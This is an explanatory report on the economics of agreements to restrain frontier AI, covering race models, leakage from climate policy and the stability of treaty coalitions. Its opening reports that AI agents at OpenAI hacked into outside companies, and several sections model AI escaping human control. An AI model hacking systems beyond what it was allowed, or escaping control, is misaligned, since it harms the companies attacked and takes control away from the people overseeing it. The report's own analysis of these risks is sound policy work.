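# Competitive disadvantage and free-riding in agreements to restrain frontier technology, and how founding coalitions grow

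## What agreements to restrain a technology ask of countries

In July 2026, employees of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools the world would need to slow down if it had to, but they do not ask for a pause. They turn to a government because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

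The signatories know this pressure at first hand, but it also gives their employers an excuse, and companies have slowed down alone. OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents hacked into outside companies that summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But six weeks is much shorter than a limit that holds for years while a rival advances, and Amodei used the same announcement to argue that only a law could secure wide compliance.

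A legislature can pass such a law and bind every company in its country at once, but nobody can bind every country that way. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and many treaties let a state leave after giving notice. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to an exception because it can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can each veto them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that most international institutions lack the means to constrain powerful states on AI, and that US withdrawals from climate accords, the World Health Organization and other bodies have undermined existing institutions. An agreement therefore has to give countries reasons of their own to join and stay.

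In this report, a restraint agreement is one in which countries limit the development, possession or use of a technology or a harmful activity. Treaties on nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer are examples. The limits bind the countries that have joined, called parties, but not the rest, called outsiders. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. It is hard to limit because the systems at the frontier this year may be commonplace two years later.

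### Three problems inside one fear

Governments that hesitate to accept limits usually say that they would fall behind. That worry mixes three problems that have different causes.

Competitive disadvantage is the ground that a restrained country loses to a less restrained one. Suppose the United States limits its AI companies and China does not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones. Many people expect that they would keep their pace and take the lead, but the article disputes this because much of China's pace comes from following American work closely. It estimates the gap at 13 or 14 months without that help. China would not be breaking an agreement by continuing, because it had not promised to limit its companies.

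Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A country that stays out of a climate agreement and keeps burning coal gets the same slower warming as the countries that paid to burn less. It may only want to avoid the expense, with no wish to overtake the countries that joined.

Secret violation occurs when a party breaks limits it has accepted and hides it. A government could sign an agreement on frontier AI, admit inspectors to its known data centres and train a forbidden system somewhere else. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues against any AI treaty on the grounds that a rival could finish a well-controlled system in secret and win before anyone could respond.

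A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. Inspections can catch a party that cheats, but they don't stop a country that never joined and is developing the technology openly. Tariffs on outsiders make staying out more expensive but don't help detect a hidden laboratory. Export controls on advanced chips may slow a rival, but they give a country with no AI ambitions no reason to share the burden of restraint. A government that objects that "the others won't comply" therefore has to specify which countries it means and whether they joined the agreement.

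### When advancing pays whatever the rival does

Axios describes the slowdown debate as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a term from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two countries each decide whether to restrain or advance the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives numbers for such a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

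| | Country B restrains | Country B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A advances** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by restraining. A does better by advancing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both advance and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

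Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first gave each country 2 for a mutual race, then cut that to 1 after setting out several ways in which a race could end in catastrophe. The cut makes a race worse for everyone but doesn't change any country's choice, because a country that holds back while the other races still gets 0. Changing that choice requires lowering the 4 that a country gets for advancing alone, and they dispute that number too. They argue that a small lead may give no decisive military advantage, and that a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre.

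In a prisoners' dilemma, a promise alone accomplishes nothing, because each country still does better by advancing after both have signed. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs. If the parties can impose a loss of 2 on a country that advances alone, its payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by restraining. There is no world authority to impose that loss, so the other parties have to do it. Their simplest threat is to start advancing again themselves, which works only if they notice the breach in time.

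### When each restrains if the other does

Replacing the 4 with a 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

| | Country B restrains | Country B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **Country A advances** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

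If A expects B to restrain, A does best by restraining too, because it gets 3 rather than 2. If A expects B to advance, A does best by advancing. The two stable outcomes are therefore mutual restraint and mutual advance, and both countries prefer the first. An agreement in this game only needs to give each side confidence that the other will comply. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* even argues that such a treaty, strictly speaking, needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

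The more a country would lose by restraining when its rival does not, the surer it must be that the rival will restrain. With the numbers above, A should restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is better than one half. If the payoff from being left behind is −10 instead of 0, the game is still a stag hunt, but A must be more than 11/12 (about 92%) sure of B. Governments that fear a permanent defeat may therefore refuse an agreement that both sides would keep.

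A penalty can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt, and so can a shared danger. The essay works this out for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Let W be the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control, D the size of the loss if the system escapes control, and p the chance of that escape. If neither country builds, both get 0. A country that builds alone can expect

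(1 − p) × W − p × D,

which is more than 0 only when p is below W / (W + D). Under that threshold the game is a prisoners' dilemma. Above it, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. Someone who thinks the disaster exactly as bad as victory is good would put the threshold at 50%. Someone who thinks it nine times as bad would put it at 10%. The harm from losing the race to a rival does not enter the formula, so the fear of defeat cannot by itself turn a stag hunt back into a prisoners' dilemma. It does raise the assurance that each side needs, as the −10 example shows.

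The weak point is W. A reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think a fast victory would let them live more or less for ever instead of dying, and such a leader would accept a much higher p.

The two camps disagree partly because they mean different things by restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one country will develop AGI whatever happens. Countries in their model choose only between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The essay assumes that if both hold back, nobody builds anything. The report therefore models an agreement to limit speed, while the essay models a ban, and we can infer little about the payoffs of one from those of the other. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation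 becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, although countries may still race. That situation is close to a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the hawks' own premises. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control, so mutual restraint is the better course.

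The tables also treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on the researchers' reading of expert surveys rather than on measurement. Depending on the gap between the countries and how bad they think the catastrophe would be, both pause, both race, or both face a stag hunt. In a fourth case, the frontrunner pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Assuring the laggard that the frontrunner will pause would not help, because the laggard already expects this and is racing because of it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition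 on superintelligence.

One-off choices leave out something important, which is that countries can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put this into a model of two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace of its own. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, and the disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms are jointly better off keeping pace with safety than racing when

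effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

The effective hazard expresses the danger of a permanent race as one constant rate. The speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed is g, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms move at top speed. The right-hand side is therefore the profit growth the firms give up by going slower. If racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the firms give up about 10 percentage points a year, and pacing benefits them jointly once the hazard exceeds 10% a year.

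A single firm has a stronger incentive to advance, because advancing alone raises its profit faster than advancing together. Of the two patterns Fudenberg and Koh compare, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do, much as in a stag hunt. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, since a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model assumes that firms maximise profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might carry over to the United States and China.

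No government has yet revealed which game it believes it is playing. Across the models, the answer depends on largely the same three factors: how large the shared danger appears, how much a country would gain by advancing alone, and how soon the other side would notice.

### Public goods and club benefits

Two-player games leave little room for a country that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Economists analyze this problem using the idea of a public good, a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one country's enjoyment does not use up. A lower risk of a worldwide disaster is one example. Roussel and colleagues describe loss of control over AI as a "public cost" for the same reason, since it would harm the developer and its rival alike. Suppose there are ten countries, and each country that restrains loses 3 but gives a benefit of 1 to all ten,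 itself included. If all restrain, each ends up with 7, but a country that stays out while the other nine restrain gets 9. A club benefit is one that the parties can share among themselves and withhold from outsiders, such as access to each other's markets or to advanced chips. If membership brings a club benefit worth more than 2, a country does better by joining, even though it would still get the public good if it stayed out.

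In a technology race, an outsider may be both a free-rider and a competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a follower adds no risk while it is behind. If the leader pauses, the follower benefits from the lower risk while closing the gap. If the follower then overtakes the leader and keeps going, it becomes the source of the danger, and the safety gained from the leader's pause is lost.

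## What a restrained country can lose to its competitors

A country that restrains a technology while others keep developing it can lose sales, firms and researchers, its technological lead, and in the worst case its military security. Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others.

Lost sales are the mildest loss for a restrained country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, warns that AI companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside, which must pay to comply. It also warns that the disadvantaged companies would lobby their governments against joining. Sales mostly recover when the limits end or competitors accept the same ones, although some customers may not come back.

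Relocation takes longer to reverse. A steelmaker that builds its next mill abroad is committed for decades. Researchers can move within weeks and later return, but the colleagues they leave behind abroad keep what they learned from them. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of them could greatly strengthen the programme of a country outside the agreement.

A country can win back a technological lead if it has kept its engineers and computing capacity. But military vulnerability may be permanent, because a rival that turns its lead into weapons the restrained country cannot defend against may also be able to stop it from recovering. The two losses should be considered separately, since a country can trail in technology for years without facing that danger.

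### Leakage

Lost sales and relocation also weaken the agreement itself, because some of the restricted activity continues elsewhere. Economists call this leakage and measure it as a ratio:

leakage = rise in outsiders' activity ÷ reduction in parties' activity.

If the parties cut their carbon emissions by 100 tons and outsiders emit 25 tons more as a result, leakage is 25% and world emissions fall by 75 tons. If leakage is above 100%, the agreement increases world emissions. Leakage can also be negative, for example when outsiders adopt cleaner technology that the parties developed. Leakage includes only the rise that the agreement causes, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe what outsiders would have emitted without the agreement.

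The amount of leakage also depends on which activity is measured. The UK government's *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* distinguishes leakage of output from leakage of emissions. If the parties make 10 tons less steel and outsiders make 5 tons more, output leakage is 50%. If the outsiders' mills also emit twice as much carbon per ton of steel as the parties' mills, emissions leakage is 100% and total emissions do not fall.

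Economists can estimate leakage in advance, by modelling how other countries would respond if some countries priced carbon, or they can study a policy after it has taken effect. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both kinds of evidence for schemes in which companies need a permit for each ton they emit. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage estimates ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. The estimate falls by almost 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort. Border charges on carbon-heavy imports and similar measures reduce estimated leakage by about 9 percentage points.

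The evidence from actual policies looks milder. Pooling the studies they trusted, Chen and colleagues find no significant effect on international trade or on the emissions that companies shift between their own sites. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used data on where multinationals emitted carbon between 2007 and 2014 to test whether the EU's scheme had pushed emissions abroad, and the review records no significant shift. Companies under carbon pricing do direct more investment elsewhere, however, especially in industries that can move easily. This happened even under China's pilot schemes, where the carbon price averaged about $5 a ton. These are effects on trade or investment, not leakage rates, so we can't compare them directly with the models' 27%.

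Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated leakage rates from observed data. Carbon prices had changed too little to be of much use, so they used energy prices, which taxes had changed much more, in 21 sectors and 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. They estimated how far higher energy prices reduced each country's emissions and the carbon embodied in its exports, then calculated what share of the reduction had reappeared abroad. The average was 25%, close to the average of the models. The rate was 7% for the United States, 14% for China and 38% for Austria, because small open economies trade more relative to what they emit. The method omits the effect of changes in world fuel prices. When a large economy burns less fuel, those prices fall and other countries burn more, so the American figure is probably too low.

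Misch and Wingender cite a higher estimate, about 40%, for an actual treaty, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which capped the emissions of richer countries. Other economists dispute that figure, partly because the caps applied to whole countries at once, which makes their effect hard to separate from other economic shocks.

Forecasts and observations differ partly because the policies were mild. CEPS's *Carbon Leakage* (2013), a report from a Brussels think tank, warned that the EU's early experience was a poor guide to the future because companies had received many permits free, a recession had cut output and carbon prices had stayed low. Models can also estimate effects across a whole economy, whereas a study of companies or factories usually covers one channel of leakage and cannot easily separate the effect of the carbon price from everything else that changed. But many models assume that capital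 stays where it is, so they leave out its movement, which is the effect observed most clearly in practice. Models may also overstate how easily production moves. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, describes a model in which 29% of lost European cement output reappears elsewhere, but also cites researchers who expected little leakage in practice because transport costs and local market conditions favour local producers.

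On this evidence, leakage reduces what a climate agreement achieves but rarely cancels it. Each ton of carbon adds to the damage, so an agreement with 25% leakage still delivers three quarters of its benefit. This doesn't carry over to frontier AI, where MIRI argues that a single reckless superintelligence project outside the agreement could make everyone else's caution worthless. But AI developers also learn from whoever is ahead. When the leader stops, its followers have less to copy and slow down too, which is negative leakage. The strength of that effect largely determines how long a paused leader stays ahead.

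### How long a paused leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint by the economist Gan (2026), uses illustrative inputs to calculate how long a leader could halt before a follower caught up.

Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries. The follower closes it in two ways. Its own research removes a fixed amount, a, each month. Learning from the leader removes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap is left. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by a + δG. If it was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

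G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The quantity u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, both at the moment of the halt. A larger u means the follower depends more on the leader.

In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind and needs about twelve months to catch up. The lead in months is the gap divided by the follower's speed before the halt, G₀ / (a + δG₀). The catch-up time is therefore (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the lead, where u = δG₀/a. For this multiple to equal 2, u must be about 3.9, and a catch-up time of twelve months then makes δ about 0.13. With the initial gap set to 100, these values give the following path.

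| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Closed per month by learning | Closed per month by own research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

At its original speed, the follower would have caught up in six months. But its progress slows as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to learn. After six months, almost a third of the gap remains.

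Gan takes the twelve-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses the formula to work backwards to how dependent the follower must be. With a six-month lead, about 80% of the follower's progress has to come from the leader. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would draw level in six months. In a fuller version of the model, where research accelerates as computing capacity grows, a follower with as much capacity as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Nobody has measured the follower's dependence directly, but ChinaTalk's estimate that China's lag would roughly double without American work to follow also suggests that it is heavy.

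A leader may also slow down without stopping. If it advances at speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a) / δ, where a is the follower's own research speed. The follower overtakes only if v is less than a and the leader doesn't reach the end of the race first. In the example above, both countries were moving at 16.7 units a month before the slowdown and the follower's own research contributes 3.4, so the leader could drop to about a fifth of its former speed and stay in front. At a tenth, the follower would pass it after about 16 months. At half speed, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely, but the time it could later halt without being overtaken shrinks from twelve months towards seven.

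### "If we slow down, a rival wins"

This argument combines four claims: the rival will not slow down, it can catch up, being ahead is decisive, and losing to the rival would be worse than the danger both countries face.

On 26 September 2026, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, but gave no basis for the figure. That is about twice ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months. The AI Futures Project assumes a lead of four to eight months in its proposals for pacing American developers.

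To Beijing, it looks as though the United States will not slow down, because President Trump has said so. But a refusal to slow down unilaterally does not show what a government would do if its rival accepted the same limits under inspection, and Trump did not address that case. The claim that a rival will not slow down assumes its decision is fixed, but an agreement is meant to change that decision.

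If the rival carries on, pausing alone might still reduce the danger substantially, but only under the strong assumption that the first country to finish can stop the other's dangerous programme. Gan's simulation assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe for a leader at full speed. If the first to finish can stop the other, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a twelve-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, cuts this to 29%. If the follower's programme runs to completion anyway, the pause only cuts the risk from 99% to 94%.

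Most countries lack the chips to catch up, but China could realistically do so. Trump's own numbers weaken this part of the argument, however. In Gan's simple model, a follower that has been keeping pace takes at least as long as its original lag to catch up, so a country with an 18-month lead could halt for at least 18 months before losing it. Trump treats a big lead as a reason not to slow down, but it would also allow the leader to slow down without falling behind.

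Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive, and in Gan's fuller model a country can lose the lead and still win the race. If the leader halts for 36 months, the follower passes it, but the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. This happens because the leader's computing capacity keeps growing during the halt, and because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front. The result assumes that the follower can't use its temporary advantage to stop the leader from restarting. If it could, by sabotage or force, a short lead might be decisive.

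### How much risk makes restraint the better choice

The remaining claim, that defeat would be worse than the shared danger, requires comparing the two risks. Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate when two rivals would both do better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. Their analysis is *Part III* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology that would let AI chips prove how their owners use them.

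They give the present balance of power a value of 1. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the country that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth V × (1 − p) × q, and keeping it is better when

V × (1 − p) × q < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(V × q).

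Their main example sets V at 1.5 and q at 75%. They conclude that a risk of about 10% could be enough to make restraint the better choice. The exact threshold is 11.1%, and at a risk of 10%, q would have to be below 74% for restraint to be better. Their appendix also misstates the risk above which restraint is better for every value of q. It gives 1/V, or 67% in their example, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/V, or 33%.

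The result depends heavily on V and q, as these thresholds from the same inequality show.

| Value of winning (V) | Breaker wins 50% of the time | Breaker wins 75% of the time | Breaker wins 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% | 78% |

Aarne and Petrie set V at 1.5 as a compromise. A government content with what it has would put V near 1, while one that valued each additional piece of territory and wealth as much as the last would put it between 2 and 10. With a 75% chance of winning, the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume would justify restraint if V were 1.5, but not if it were 2.

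They start their risk estimate from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10%, arguing that an uncoordinated race must be more dangerous and that the survey probably missed lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. The 10% figure is a judgement, and it leaves no margin in their own example. They also assume that an agreement removes the major risks altogether. If it left a 5% chance of catastrophe, the threshold would rise from 11% to about 16%.

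The assumption they find least realistic is that defeat is no better than catastrophe, since most states would prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 20%. Someone who thinks defeat is worse than catastrophe should be more willing to keep an agreement, because breaking it restarts a race that the breaker loses a quarter of the time. If losing is worth −1, breaking the agreement is worth less than 1 even with no risk of catastrophe. Fear of defeat is therefore no reason to break an agreement that the rival is keeping.

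A government that believes it is far ahead will put its chance of winning higher than 75%. At 90%, it will prefer restraint only if it sees a risk of catastrophe above 26%, so a larger lead makes a pause safer but less attractive. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to bring the leader in. If these raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2, the risk threshold would fall back to 11%.

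## Free-riding and the size of stable coalitions

Even a government that wants an agreement to succeed may prefer to stay out, because outsiders enjoy a public good without contributing to it. In economists' simplest model of agreements that countries can freely join or leave, three countries join, however many there are and however serious the harm.

### The stability test

The test used here comes from research on cartels. Firms in a cartel sell less to keep the price high, while firms outside it sell as much as they like at that price. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, found that the outsiders get a disproportionate share of the benefits, but that a finite number of firms with identical costs can always form some stable cartel.

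A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Each country assumes that nobody else will join or leave in response to its decision, but expects the remaining members to adjust how much they do.

Hoel applied the test to environmental treaties in 1992. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce, and found that they tend to stay small when countries have much to gain from cooperating.

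### Why the simplest model stops at three

Suppose N identical countries can each make an effort, such as cutting emissions. Each unit of effort, whoever makes it, gives every country a benefit of 1. A country that makes an effort of q bears a cost of q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

An outsider counts only its own benefit. It adds effort until the next unit would cost more than 1, which happens at q = 1. A coalition of n members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member goes on to q = n. World effort is then n² + (N − n), and each country gets that amount minus its own cost:

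member: n² + (N − n) − n²/2

outsider: n² + (N − n) − 1/2

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition of n − 1. The difference between what it would get outside and what it gets inside is

gain from leaving = (n − 1)(n − 3) / 2.

A member's gain from leaving is zero in a coalition of three and positive in any larger one. Karp and Simon (2012), whose general formula in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* leads to this result, assume that an indifferent country joins, so the stable size is three. Neither the total number of countries nor the severity of the harm appears in the formula. If each unit of effort were worth ten times as much, every payoff would be a hundred times larger and the stable size would still be three.

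With ten countries, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | World effort | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member would get by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50 instead of 9.5. But a country that then leaves gets 81.5, because the other nine keep up almost the same effort. Even in a coalition of four, each member gets 14 but would get 15.5 by leaving, so one leaves. The remaining three achieve 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With a hundred countries, a coalition of three would achieve about 0.1%.

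Karp and Simon divide the effect of joining a coalition into a loss and a gain. A fourth country first has to raise its effort from 1 to 3 to match the existing members, which brings it 2 in benefits and costs it 4, a loss of 2. All four members then raise their effort from 3 to 4, because the coalition now counts the benefit to one more country. This second step brings the newcomer 4 in benefits and costs it 3.5, a gain of 0.5, so joining leaves it 1.5 worse off. The gain is 0.5 for every newcomer, but the loss rises from 0.5 for the third member to 2 for the fourth and 4.5 for the fifth.

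### Large memberships and small gains

Real environmental agreements are much larger than this, averaging 25 member countries according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*.

Part of the explanation is that large agreements often require little. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counted 186 parties to the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, which declares concerns and intentions but sets no specific cuts. Only 38 industrialised countries originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol that followed, and the United States withdrew in 2001. The few studies that had measured the effects of such treaties found that countries cut pollution by about as much as they would have without them.

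*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997, revised 1998) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. In its model, each country either restrains or does not. As in the earlier example, each country that restrains gives a benefit of 1 to all ten countries. If a country must give up 2.5 to restrain, two countries restraining together would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, but three would each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Each of the three knows that the other two would stop if it left, so it stays. A fourth country would give up 2.5 for an extra benefit of 1, so it stays out. The stable coalition is the smallest group whose members gain from restraining together, and that group grows as countries have to give up more to restrain.

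| Cost of restraint | Stable coalition | Total gain if all ten restrain | Total gain from the stable coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 45 | 27 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries join only when the cost of restraint is almost as large as the benefit. Barrett also gives an example in which 150 countries cooperate fully, but each pays 149 to receive 150.

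The gain from cooperation can be small even when the problem is large. Barrett argues that banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was so valuable and so cheap that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. Cooperation could therefore add little to what those countries would have done alone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals, still had to attract poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and it used trade penalties to deter countries from staying out.

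The claim that countries cooperate least where cooperation is most valuable does not hold under all cost assumptions. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, reject it as a general rule after varying how sharply costs rise with effort. A sharper rise makes the stable coalition smaller, but the gain from cooperation does not consistently increase or decrease.

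### Why free-riding may be a harder problem than compliance

Scholars of international law and politics disagreed about whether treaties need sanctions against parties that break them. Barrett replied that it is harder to keep countries in an agreement than to make them comply. The worst a party can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop it from leaving will also stop it from cheating.

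A threat that the other parties would carry out is hard to find. Suppose all ten countries restrain at a cost of 2.5 and get 7.5 each, until one of them stops. The other nine threaten to stop as well until the offender has made amends by restraining alone. Each of the nine would get only 1 during the punishment but 7.5 if they forgave the offender, so they will forgive it, and the offender knows this. With only three countries, each of the other two gets 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so the threat is credible. Three is again the limit. When the cost of restraint does not depend on how many countries join, Barrett finds that the limit stays the same even if every country always keeps its promises.

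His argument assumes that everyone can see who is restraining, so it doesn't show that secret violation is a minor problem. Finus, who treats joining and complying as separate conditions, reports more than 300 violations a year of the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species. He also reports that customs officers regularly intercepted ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol had banned.

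### Attempts to get past three

Barrett's 1994 paper also includes a version of its model in which members choose their effort first and outsiders respond. Moving first makes no difference if every unit of effort is worth the same, because outsiders then do the same amount whatever the members do. But if extra effort is worth less as the total grows, outsiders do less when members do more. Members can take advantage of this by doing less themselves and leaving more to the outsiders. Membership is then less of a burden, so larger coalitions can hold together. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) points out that these coalitions achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

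Later work has not resolved the problems with this version. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that membership again stops at three when the basic model requires every country's emissions to stay above zero. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) uses more general cost and benefit functions and finds that large coalitions become stable only when cutting emissions gets much cheaper. Countries could then get the same benefits by acting independently.

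Karp and Simon change the cost curve instead. They prove that a stable coalition has at most three members if benefits are linear and the cost of the next unit of effort climbs at a steady or increasing rate. If that cost climbs steeply at first and then flattens, a coalition of any size can be stable. Costs may follow this path when a country can choose among several technologies, such as coal, gas and solar power. Once the curve is flat, one more member leads the others to do much more, so a country gains a lot by joining.

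Karp and Simon's construction requires existing members to do much more each time a country joins. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* calculates that a fourth member's arrival must triple each member's effort, and a fifth's must multiply it by five. No country can cut more than all its emissions, so a coalition that still has many countries left to recruit must be doing almost nothing. In one example, 23 of 100 countries form a stable coalition, and when the last of them joins, the others raise their effort more than a hundredfold. Even then, each member's effort is only 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of what full cooperation would require. A coalition of all countries avoids this problem. A partial coalition can also avoid it if the cost curve turns steep again exactly where membership stops, a coincidence the paper describes as unlikely.

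Another criticism of the standard test is that it assumes a country deciding whether to leave ignores whether others would then leave too. In the example of ten countries whose costs rise with effort, a member of a coalition of five expects a payoff of 21.5 if it leaves and the other four stay. But those four would not be stable. When another member left, the first leaver's payoff would fall to 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had as a member. If every country looks ahead in this way, coalitions of three, five and eight are stable, and the coalition of eight secures 76% of the gain from full cooperation. Vosooghi also finds much larger coalitions than the standard test allows, using a combined model of the economy and the climate in which countries are farsighted and differ from one another.

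More optimistic economists have argued that even a coalition of all countries can be stable. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted this view with the small-coalition thesis. One optimistic model assumes that if any country leaves, all the others go back to acting alone. A country that left the full coalition of ten would then get 9.5 instead of 50, so none would leave. But the threat to dissolve the coalition is hard to believe, because the remaining nine would get 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate and only 9.5 by acting alone.

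Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, look for a threat that the nine would carry out. In their model, countries that don't sign a long-term agreement today can negotiate again later. If one of the ten refuses, the other nine can sign without it and get 41.5 a year permanently, or wait a year at 9.5 and then get 50 a year with all ten in the agreement. They prefer to wait if they value next year's payoffs at 79% or more of this year's. In that case, the tenth country loses a year of cooperation by refusing and gains nothing.

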